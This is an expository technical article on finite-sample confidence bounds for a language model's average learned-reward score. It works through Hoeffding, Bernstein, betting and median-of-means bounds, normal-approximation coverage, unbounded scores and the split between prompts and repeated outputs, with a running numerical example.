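# Finite-sample guarantees for the average reward of a language model scored by a learned reward model

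## What is being estimated, and what a guarantee says

A language model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. To measure the model's quality with a single number, evaluators often collect a set of prompts, have the model answer them, score each answer with a second model called a reward model, and average the scores. This average depends partly on chance, because other prompts, or other answers to the same prompts, would have given a somewhat different figure. A finite-sample guarantee is a mathematical bound on how far the average can plausibly lie from the value that unlimited sampling would give, at the sample size the evaluator actually used.

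### The policy

Researchers call the language model under evaluation the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy π gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y, where an output is a complete sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the phrase of Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, a language model "is a probability distribution over strings". The policy builds an output from left to right. At each step it computes a distribution over the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and draws one token from it. The probability of the whole output is the product of these steps:

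π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

with one factor for each of the T tokens. Real outputs vary in length, but this does no harm to the theory. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, cap the length and fill up shorter outputs with a dedicated padding token, so that T can stand for one fixed number.

Anything that changes these probabilities changes the policy. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a policy by its decoding settings and its stopping rule, including any cap on length. The setting evaluators are most often tempted to change is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token distribution. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which removes the noise from sampling tokens. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the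 temperature for that purpose. In its example, a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature 0 it gets every question right on which that probability exceeds 1/2, and the average rises to 3/4 because the evaluator is now measuring a different policy.

Comparing two such distributions calls for a measure of distance. The usual one here is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For distributions μ and ν on a finite set, Li (2026), in *Matrix-Decoupled Concentration for Autoregressive Sequences*, writes it in two equivalent ways:

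TV(μ, ν) = ½ Σₐ |μ(a) − ν(a)| = the maximum of |μ(B) − ν(B)| over all events B.

Suppose the next token is "yes", "no" or "maybe" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after one opening, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after another. The total variation distance between these distributions is half of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is convenient for work on average rewards because, for any score between 0 and 1, the averages under μ and ν differ by at most TV(μ, ν).

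### The learned reward and the target reward

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. It is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes. Developers usually train it on comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two outputs than to rate one on a scale. In each comparison, a person (or, increasingly, another language model) sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one.

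The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to scores. It gives each output a score s(x, y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers output y to output y′ at

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)) over the dataset, which is the same as maximising the probability of the recorded choices.

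Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences in score matter in this formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves them unchanged, because both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt. The average score across prompts depends on these constants, which comparisons alone do not determine, so a raw average of 2.3 has no meaning by itself.

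The raw scores also have no upper or lower limit, which matters more for a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest exponential tail bound, holds for any distribution of rewards but requires a known range, as *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Evaluators can supply the range by clipping the scores or by passing them through a function such as σ. The choice of interval is a convention; Razin and colleagues use −1 to 1 and remark that any bounded interval would do. The choice of map has more effect, because the average of the mapped scores generally differs from the mapped average. Raw scores of 0 and 4 average to 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, but σ(0) and σ(4) average to only 0.74. An evaluator has to choose the map before looking at the sample and then treat it as the last step of the reward model. The learned reward r(x, y) is the output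 of that step, here always between 0 and 1.

The standard reward model scores a whole output once, at the final token, and discards what the network computes at all earlier positions, in both training and use, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Lambert's textbook describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the answer will end up correct, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. A general-purpose language model with written grading instructions can also act as the judge. The same sampling theory applies to all of these once the evaluator fixes a rule that reduces the result to one number per output.

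The evaluator would like to average the target reward, r⋆(x, y), which is the quantity that the learned reward should predict, such as a careful human rating on the same scale from 0 to 1. Razin and colleagues call it the ground truth reward and treat it as unknown. People can supply it for particular outputs, at some expense, but nobody can evaluate it on demand for every output a policy might produce, so evaluators use a learned reward instead.

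### The average and its two errors

The average learned reward, J, is the expected value of r(x, y) when x is drawn from the population of prompts and y from the policy's distribution for x. The average target reward, J⋆, is the same expectation with r⋆ in place of r.

Computing J exactly would mean adding up the reward of every possible output, weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs 500 tokens long, there are more than 10²³⁴⁹ of them for a single prompt. So the evaluator samples: n prompts x₁, …, xₙ, and for each prompt K separate outputs yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₖ. The estimate is the plain average of all nK scores,

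Ĵ = (1 / nK) Σᵢ Σⱼ r(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Re and colleagues give the standard result that the variance of the average of M independent samples is the variance of one score divided by M. With one output per prompt and independently drawn prompts, M is n.

The distance that matters in the end is the one between Ĵ, the number on the page, and J⋆. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split it with the triangle inequality, which states that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. With J as the third point,

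|Ĵ − J⋆| ≤ |Ĵ − J| + |J − J⋆|.

The term |Ĵ − J| is the sampling error, which arises because the evaluator saw only some prompts and some outputs. The term |J − J⋆| is the reward-model error, the gap between the average reward the model assigns and the average that careful raters would have given. (Tang and colleagues include another term for a penalty that developers add during training, but it vanishes here because a plain average of rewards has no penalty.) The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel. The bound is then larger than the total error, but an evaluator who sees only learned rewards cannot tell when this happens.

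Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but not the reward-model error, which does not depend on n or K. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with rewards of 0 and 1, where the judge passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the right ones. If a weak model gets half its answers right, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. If a strong model gets 90% right, the judge passes 84%. The estimate is too high for the weak model and too low for the strong one, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Scoring a million answers from the weak model would give a precise estimate of 60%, although its true accuracy is 50%.

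Sampling alone gives guarantees only on |Ĵ − J|. A bound on the reward-model error has to come from how well the reward model fits its training data and how far the policy's outputs have drifted from that data.

### What the guarantee promises

A finite-sample guarantee for the sampling error has the form |Ĵ − J| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator chooses the failure probability δ, and a theorem gives the error margin ε for the particular n and K. The probability describes the sampling procedure, since any single average is either within ε of J or not. If the evaluator repeated the sampling many times with fresh prompts and outputs, the average would be within ε of J in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions.

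Most published error bars rest on the central limit theorem, which is weaker than a finite-sample guarantee. The theorem states that the distribution of an average approaches a bell curve as the sample grows, which justifies the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Because it describes only the limit, it doesn't establish how good the approximation is at n = 50 or n = 1,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how far these intervals fall short of 95% coverage. They drew a model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, generated many small right-or-wrong benchmarks from it, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks.

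Bowyer and colleagues consider the approximation sound with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends it for any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance. For an ordinary spread of rewards at n = 1,000, they are probably right, and using it loses little in practice. The approximation can fail when rewards are lopsided. Suppose a policy earns reward 1 on all but one output in a thousand, and 0 on that one. A sample of 1,000 independent outputs will contain no failures about 37% of the time. The sample variance is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1 and misses the true average of 0.999. The error is only 0.001, but that is the entire failure rate, which is what someone concerned with rare failures wants to measure. A finite-sample guarantee avoids this problem because it holds for every distribution of rewards within the stated range.

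A bound that covers the worst distribution will usually be wider than necessary for the actual one. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows this tradeoff between reliable coverage and narrow intervals for quantities harder to estimate than an average, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. In Ye's simulations, the intervals with a finite-sample proof held their stated coverage throughout, while a common bootstrap method, which resamples the observed data to estimate their spread, fell short in 41 of 135 settings. But on real model outputs with up to 128 runs per problem, Ye's finite-sample intervals were wider than those of a competing large-sample method.

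Any such statement also depends on what is treated as random. Tokens are random because the policy samples them, but prompts can be treated as either random or fixed. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as draws from a large unseen population, so the target is performance on questions of that kind. Ye mostly treats the benchmark as fixed, so a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions. This choice can greatly change how uncertain the score is. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its score on that benchmark has no sampling noise, but a new draw of problems could easily be harder or easier. Below, the prompts are independent draws from a population, and J is an average over that population.

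The policy and the reward model must stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues use one version of the scorer, and where a judge might give a different score on a second call, they store and reuse its first score. Their error statements therefore apply to that frozen scoring function and do not cover the judge's own variability. The policy and the reward model must also be fixed before the sample is drawn. If a developer fine-tunes the reward model on the outputs it is about to score, or tries ten policies and reports the one with the best average, the sample has influenced what is being measured and the simple guarantee no longer applies.

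### The running example

We use the following example throughout. An evaluator draws n = 1,000 prompts independently from the population of interest and samples K = 1 output for each. Every output has T = 500 tokens, the learned reward lies between 0 and 1, and the evaluator accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05. The evaluator wants to find a margin ε such that, with probability at least 0.95, the average of the 1,000 scores lies within ε of J.

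The evaluator estimates the average from 1,000 independent scores between 0 and 1, one for each output. The sample's half a million tokens are not independent observations, since each token depends on the ones before it. The 500 tokens in each output matter only through how widely its score can vary.

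## How the error shrinks with the number of outputs

### Independent scores from dependent tokens

The 1,000 scores in the running example are independent because each score, rᵢ = r(xᵢ, yᵢ), depends only on its own prompt and output. Statisticians have studied averages of independent bounded numbers since long before language models existed, and their results apply here unchanged. (With K above 1, outputs that share a prompt are no longer independent, a complication for the next section.)

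Counting every token as an observation instead would make the error margin √500, or about 22, times too small.

### Hoeffding's bound

Suppose every possible score lies in an interval of length B. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for any t > 0,

P(|Ĵ − J| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/B²).

The proof is short, and later bounds reuse its steps. Pick any number λ > 0. The average exceeds J by at least t exactly when exp(λ Σᵢ(rᵢ − J)) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity with mean M reaches a level a with probability at most M/a. So

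P(Ĵ − J ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt) · E[exp(λ Σᵢ(rᵢ − J))].

The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. The right-hand side therefore contains the nth power of E[exp(λ(r − J))], the moment generating function of r − J. This is the only step that uses independence.

Hoeffding's lemma then bounds each copy by exp(λ²B²/8). The logarithm of the moment generating function has value zero and slope zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative at λ is the variance of the reward under a reweighted distribution, in which each reward r is weighted in proportion to exp(λr). The reweighted rewards still lie in the same interval of length B, so they are all within B/2 of its midpoint and their variance is at most B²/4. Integrating twice bounds the logarithm by λ²B²/8.

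Together, these steps give P(Ĵ − J ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λnt + nλ²B²/8) for every λ. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4t/B², where it equals exp(−2nt²/B²). The same argument gives the same bound on P(J − Ĵ ≥ t), and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Setting the bound equal to δ and solving gives the margin for a given n, or the n for a given margin:

ε = B √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)  and  n = B² ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

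With B = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. If the 1,000 scores average 0.70, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that J lies between 0.657 and 0.743. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs, so a margin of 0.01 needs about 18,400. Raising the confidence to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) with the same 1,000 outputs widens the margin only to 0.062, because δ enters through a logarithm under a square root. The margin does not depend on T, so it is the same for outputs of five tokens and of five thousand.

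### Using the spread of the scores

Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest variance that the range permits, B²/4, which occurs when half the scores sit at each end of the interval. Many reward models produce scores that cluster much more tightly. Write τ for the standard deviation of a single score (σ already stands for the logistic function). A finer bound on the moment generating function, due to Bernstein and Bennett, keeps track of τ as well as the range. In the form that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give for one side, applied to both sides, it yields

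|Ĵ − J| ≤ τ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + B ln(2/δ) / 3n

with probability at least 1 − δ. When τ takes its largest value, B/2, the first term equals Hoeffding's margin. When τ is smaller the first term shrinks in proportion, and the second term fades faster, as 1/n. For τ = 0.1 the running example gives 0.0086 + 0.0012, or about 0.0098, less than a quarter of Hoeffding's 0.043.

The trouble is that the evaluator doesn't know τ. Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample standard deviation τ̂ and pay for the substitution:

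|Ĵ − J| ≤ τ̂ √(2 ln(4/δ) / n) + 7B ln(4/δ) / 3(n − 1).

The bound has ln(4/δ) instead of ln(2/δ) because the failure probability is split four ways, between the two sides of the interval and two ways each side can fail. The sample average can fall too far from the true mean, or the sample can be less spread out than the population. To cover the second case, the proof bounds τ by τ̂ + B√(2 ln(4/δ)/(n − 1)), which holds except with probability δ/4. Substituting this into Bernstein's bound adds at most 2B ln(4/δ)/(n − 1). Adding the coefficient 1/3 from Bernstein's last term to this 2 gives the constant 7/3.

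If the 1,000 scores have a sample standard deviation of τ̂ = 0.1, the two terms are 0.0094 and 0.0102, for a margin of about 0.020. More than half of the margin comes from uncertainty about the spread, since the true standard deviation could still be as high as 0.19 under this bound. The bound still requires far fewer outputs than Hoeffding's. If the sample standard deviation stays at 0.1, a margin of 0.01 takes about 2,500 outputs instead of 18,400.

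The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that estimating the variance widens the bound relatively little, and mentions a refinement by Gao and Zhou that changes n − 1 to n in the last term. This is a fair description for large samples. At τ = 0.1, the empirical bound is about a fifth wider than Bernstein's when n = 100,000, but twice as wide when n = 1,000. With 100 outputs the empirical bound is 0.133, barely narrower than Hoeffding's 0.136, and with 50 outputs it is wider than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound is also narrower when the scores spread widely, which at n = 1,000 means a sample standard deviation above about 0.35. An evaluator has to choose between the formulas before seeing the scores, because reporting whichever bound turns out narrower gives the guarantee two chances to fail.

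### Betting intervals

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter intervals by testing every candidate value m for the mean in a separate imaginary game. Take scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator starts each game with one unit of money and, before seeing each score, chooses a stake λᵢ. The score then multiplies the money by

1 + λᵢ(rᵢ − m).

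The stake may depend on earlier scores but not on the coming one, and it must be small enough that the factor cannot go negative. If m is the true mean J, every factor has expected value 1 whatever the stake, so the expected money at the end is still 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the evaluator finishes with at least 1/δ is then at most δ. The evaluator discards each m whose game ends with at least 1/δ and keeps the rest, which include J with probability at least 1 − δ.

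Suppose the first twelve scores are all 0.8, and the evaluator is testing m = 0.5 with a stake fixed at 1. Each score multiplies the money by 1.3. After twelve scores the evaluator holds 23.3 units, which is more than 1/0.05 = 20, so it can rule out 0.5. Hoeffding's interval for the same scores starts at 0.41, so it still contains 0.5.

The advantage has two sources. First, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that Hoeffding's inequality also corresponds to a game, but its factors generally have an expected value below 1 even when m is the true mean, so the evaluator loses money needlessly. Second, the stakes can adapt to earlier scores. When those scores have varied little, the evaluator can safely stake more and rule out false values of m sooner. The drawback is that the interval usually has no formula, so a computer has to search for its ends. The interval can also depend slightly on the order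 in which the scores arrive. For a simpler variant, a closed-form empirical Bernstein interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried averaging over random orderings and found that this neither helped nor hurt.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, explain why these intervals do so well in simulations. For large n, with suitable stakes, the betting interval is no wider than Bernstein's, even though it doesn't need the true variance, which Bernstein's requires. They also prove a lower limit on the width of any valid interval, set by how hard it is to distinguish the actual distribution of scores from the closest one with a different mean. The betting interval is within a factor of two of this limit, apart from a logarithmic correction. Better methods for bounded scores can therefore narrow the interval only a little further, and a much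 smaller margin requires more outputs or extra knowledge about the reward.

The table gives the margins in the running example for two values of the standard deviation. In the empirical Bernstein row, the standard deviation is the sample standard deviation. The betting row shows only the leading term of a large-sample upper limit, so the actual margin at n = 1,000 can be a little larger.

| Method | Must know | Margin, τ = 0.5 | Margin, τ = 0.1 |
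|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Bernstein | range and τ | 0.044 | 0.0098 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | range | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | range | 0.043 | 0.0086 |
| Normal approximation | nothing, but no finite-sample proof | 0.031 | 0.0062 |

### How often the normal approximation misses

The last row of the table gives the narrowest interval in both columns, but whether an evaluator can trust it depends on n and the shape of the score distribution. Two sets of simulations give a fairly good idea of when it is unreliable.

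Bowyer and colleagues measured the 92.5% coverage at 100 questions by drawing 100 values of a model's true accuracy and generating 200 datasets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 datasets in total. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, coverage moved by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A nominal 95% interval with 92.5% coverage misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, or one and a half times as often as it should. The bootstrap was also poorly calibrated. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some normal-approximation intervals extended past 0 or 1, and others collapsed to a single point because the model got every question right or every question wrong.

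Better intervals are easy to obtain when every score is 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed one, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both came close to their stated coverage even on small datasets. The Clopper–Pearson interval inverts an exact binomial test and so has a true finite-sample guarantee, though they find it wider than necessary. If the policy from the previous section, which fails once in a thousand outputs, produces no failures in a sample of 1,000, the normal approximation gives a lower limit of exactly 1. The lower limit is 0.957 from Hoeffding, 0.990 from empirical Bernstein, 0.9962 from Wilson and 0.9963 from Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's limit is therefore more than ten times as far below 1 as Clopper–Pearson's.

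Learned rewards usually take values between 0 and 1, but for a single model's score Bowyer and colleagues simulated only right-or-wrong answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) covers more kinds of score. It introduces evalstats, a Python package that picks an interval based on the type of score, and tests the candidate intervals by simulation. For single averages, the synthetic data include 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. Some are deliberately awkward, such as one in which 70% of the scores are exactly zero. Arawjo ran 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of distribution and sample size. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean, and the last column gives the lowest coverage in any combination.

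| Scores | Interval | n = 15 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Normal approximation | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| 0 or 1 | Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| 0 to 1 | Student's t | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
| 0 to 1 | Bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 37.4% |
| 0 to 1 | Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 1 to 5 | Student's t | 94.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.7% |

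Student's t interval widens the normal approximation slightly to account for estimating the variance. The logit-t interval is computed on the log-odds scale and its endpoints are converted back, so it always stays between 0 and 1. The collapse for pass/fail scores happens because many samples contain no passes. With a pass rate of 2%, this is true of 74% of samples of size 15, and each of them gives an interval of zero width at zero.

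These averages depend on the mix of distributions, which is harsher than ordinary benchmarks. Arawjo also drew small samples from real results, using 15 model-benchmark pairs from one public collection and six models on nine benchmarks from another set of runs, and treated the mean over the full benchmark as the true mean. On the continuous scores, the t interval contained the true mean 93.4% of the time at n = 15 and 94.8% at n = 50. On pass/fail scores, the normal-approximation interval still contained it only 84.9% of the time at n = 15.

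Based on this evidence, evalstats uses Wilson for pass/fail scores and logit-t for numeric ones, and it reports no statistics below 15 items. Logit-t seems a sensible default for a learned reward at small n, but the evidence for it comes from simulations, and coverage fell to 90.4% in the worst case tried. Hoeffding's guaranteed interval is much wider. It spans 0.27 at n = 100, while the logit-t intervals averaged 0.14 across all the sample sizes, most of which were below 100. The proven bounds are worth the extra width when the distribution is lopsided, when δ is very small, or when someone else has to rely on the result without having seen how the scores are distributed.

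### Scores without a known range

Every guarantee so far has used B, but a raw reward-model score comes with no stated range. The range is finite for each prompt, because a capped output length and a finite vocabulary allow only finitely many outputs. But nobody knows the highest possible score, and the largest score in a sample of 1,000 can't be used in its place.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that without a limit of this kind the problem has no useful solution. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, for any such distribution of scores and any number m, the method's interval must contain m with probability at least 1 − δ.

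To see why, suppose a policy's raw scores average 2, and we alter it so that one output in a million scores ten million higher. The true mean rises from 2 to 12. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain none of the altered outputs 99.9% of the time, so the evaluator sees the same scores as before, and the same interval has to cover both 2 and 12. A rarer output with a larger score could raise the mean by any amount. The normal approximation gives no protection, because it would produce a narrow interval around 2 in both cases.

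Clipping or squashing the scores into a bounded range restores all the results above, but only for the average of the bounded score. The change of scale can also reverse a comparison between policies. A policy that scores 0 on half its outputs and 4 on the other half has a raw average of 2, higher than a policy that always scores 1.8. If we apply the logistic function σ to each score, the first policy averages 0.74 and the second 0.86. Neither ranking is wrong, since they compare different averages, but an evaluator who cares mostly about avoiding bad outputs may prefer the second policy.

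Clipping at ±c leaves scores between −c and c unchanged. If the evaluator knows that the mean square of the raw score is at most q, then clipping moves the average by at most q/(4c). With q = 4, clipping at ±10 moves the average by at most 0.1, but the range is now 20, so Hoeffding's margin in the running example grows to 0.86. Clipping at ±2 reduces the margin to 0.17 but raises the bound on the shift to 0.5.

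A second approach leaves the scores unbounded and assumes that their tails are thin. Hoeffding's proof used the range only to show that E[exp(λ(r − J))] is at most exp(λ²B²/8). If the same inequality holds for every λ with some number V in place of B², the rest of the proof goes through and gives

P(|Ĵ − J| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/V).

V is called a variance proxy, and a distribution that has one is called sub-Gaussian. For a bell curve, V is 4τ². Bounded scores always have a variance proxy, since V = B² works, and sometimes a much smaller V does. For unbounded scores, being sub-Gaussian is a strong assumption. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, point out that it limits the growth of every moment. No sample can confirm the assumption, for the same reason that no sample could reveal the one output in a million.

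If the evaluator instead assumes only a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of τ/√(nδ) for the plain average, which is 0.14τ in the running example. This margin shrinks with n at the same rate as Hoeffding's, but it grows much faster as δ decreases, and at δ = 0.001 it is a full standard deviation. Lugosi and Mendelson explain that this is essentially the best possible margin for the plain average under this assumption, because a few rare, huge scores can pull the average far from the true mean.

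The median-of-means estimator does better. The evaluator splits the n scores into k blocks of m′ = n/k scores each, averages each block, and reports the median of the block averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within 2τ/√m′ of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do. The number of bad blocks is a sum of independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it however wild the scores are, and it bounds the probability of such a majority by exp(−k/8). Choosing k as 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, gives

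error ≤ τ √(32 ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm is back, for any distribution with a finite variance.

The constant of 32 makes the median-of-means margin large at ordinary confidence levels. In the running example, the evaluator would use 24 blocks of about 42 scores, and the guaranteed margin would be 0.31τ, more than twice the Chebyshev margin for the plain average. Median-of-means has the better guarantee only when δ is below about 0.006. At δ = 0.001, its margin is roughly 0.47τ, compared with 1.0τ from Chebyshev. The estimate also depends on δ, which sets the number of blocks, so two evaluators with the same scores and different confidence levels would report different averages.

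No estimator can improve on the form of this bound. Lugosi and Mendelson prove this with two distributions that are zero except with a small probability p, when the first gives a score of +c and the second a score of −c. Their means are therefore pc and −pc. In the running example, p would be about 0.0018, and 16% of samples of 1,000 would contain only zeros. An evaluator with such a sample cannot tell which distribution produced it, so any estimate is off by at least pc for one of them. For a fixed τ, every estimator therefore has an error of at least a constant times τ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability δ on one of the two distributions.

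If even the variance is infinite, averages converge more slowly. When only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the best guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many outputs. (Heavy tails in the error of the learned reward cause a separate problem, which arises later with the target reward.)

Both finite-variance margins also contain τ, which the evaluator has to supply from outside the sample. Maurer and Pontil could estimate it safely only because they knew the range of the scores. With unbounded scores, the one output in a million that moves the mean by 10 also raises the standard deviation to about 10,000, and a sample that misses that output shows neither effect. For most evaluations, it is therefore simpler to choose a bounded scale in advance and accept that J is an average on that scale.

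## Prompts, repeated outputs, early stopping and several policies

The running example samples one output for each of 1,000 different prompts. The evaluator could instead sample ten outputs for each of 100 prompts and still have 1,000 scores. These scores would not be independent, because outputs for a hard prompt all tend to score low. The bounds for independent scores would therefore not apply to them directly.

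### Two sources of sampling error

In two-stage sampling, the evaluator first draws n prompts from the population and then samples K outputs for each. Let g(x) be the policy's expected reward on prompt x, which is the average that unlimited outputs for that prompt would give, and let rᵢⱼ be the score of the jth output for the ith prompt. The sampling error is then the sum of two parts:

Ĵ − J = (1/n) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − J) + (1/nK) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − g(xᵢ)).

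The first part depends on whether the evaluator happened to draw easy or hard prompts, and the second on whether the policy happened to produce good or bad outputs for them. The second part has mean zero whatever prompts came up, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add. The first averages n independent terms. The second averages nK terms, which are independent given the prompts. Hence

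Var(Ĵ) = τ_b²/n + τ_w²/(nK).

The between-prompt variance τ_b² is the variance of g(x) over the population of prompts. The within-prompt variance τ_w² is the variance of scores among outputs for a single prompt, averaged over prompts. Their sum is τ², the variance of a single score.

K appears only in the second term. More outputs per prompt make the estimates of g at the sampled prompts more precise but give no information about g at other prompts, so the variance cannot fall below τ_b²/n however large K is.

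In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) derive this formula for right-or-wrong answers. They sampled 50 answers per question from four open-weight models on four benchmarks. On MuSR, which has 756 reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0% with a standard error of 1.00 percentage points. One answer per question would have given a standard error of 1.65 points, so sampling 50 times as many answers reduced it by only about 40%. Sampling one answer to each of 37,800 different questions, the same total number of answers, would have reduced it to 0.23 points.

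The formula can also help detect faulty runs. Each round of answers is a complete run of the benchmark, so the within-prompt term predicts the gap between the best and worst of the 50 runs. On MMLU-Pro, with 12,187 questions, the predicted gap is about 1.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.5 for Ministral 8B, close to the 1.3 and 1.5 that Zhang, Cai and Chen report. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted gap is 1.0 but the reported gap is 10.0. Token sampling cannot plausibly explain that difference, so something else probably differed between the runs.

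The share of the variance that lies between prompts, ρ = τ_b²/τ², is also the correlation between two outputs for the same prompt. K outputs for one prompt are therefore as informative as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, a formula given in *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method for language models. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard errors above imply that ρ is about a third on MuSR, a half on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and three-quarters on MMLU-Pro. Even unlimited answers to one MMLU-Pro question are thus only about as informative as single answers to 1.35 new questions.

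### The two-stage bound

Tang and colleagues turn the same split into a finite-sample guarantee. Let Ĵ_∞ be the average of g over the n sampled prompts. Given the prompts, Ĵ averages nK independent scores with mean Ĵ_∞, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds |Ĵ − Ĵ_∞|. In turn, Ĵ_∞ averages n independent values between 0 and 1 with mean J, so the inequality also bounds |Ĵ_∞ − J|. Allowing each bound a failure probability of δ/2 and adding them gives, once the training penalty in their theorem is set to zero,

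|Ĵ − J| ≤ √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.094 at K = 1 and 0.062 at K = 10, and it approaches 0.047 as K grows.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the prompt averages is simpler and gives a tighter bound. The average of the K scores for each prompt lies between 0 and 1, and the n averages are independent, so the inequality gives 0.043 for every K. This is below even the limit of the two-stage bound as K grows. The two-stage bound is looser because it allows each part of the error a variance of 1/4, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, although τ_b² and τ_w² can sum to at most 1/4.

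The evaluator can likewise treat the n prompt averages as the data for all the intervals in the previous section. Hoeffding's margin then does not depend on K, but a variance-based margin shrinks as K grows, because the standard deviation of a prompt average is √(τ_b² + τ_w²/K). Suppose τ_b² = 0.02 and τ_w² = 0.04, and the sample variance of the prompt averages equals their true variance. With 1,000 prompts, Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein margin is 0.033 at K = 1 and 0.026 at K = 4, and no value of K brings it below 0.023.

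### Dividing a fixed budget

If every output takes the same compute and a new prompt adds none, the best choice is one output per prompt (K = 1). With N = nK outputs in total, the variance is (Kτ_b² + τ_w²)/N, which for fixed N grows with K whenever prompts differ in mean reward. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same rule for an average of log-likelihoods, and Tang and colleagues reach it from their bound, whose first term grows as √K when N is fixed.

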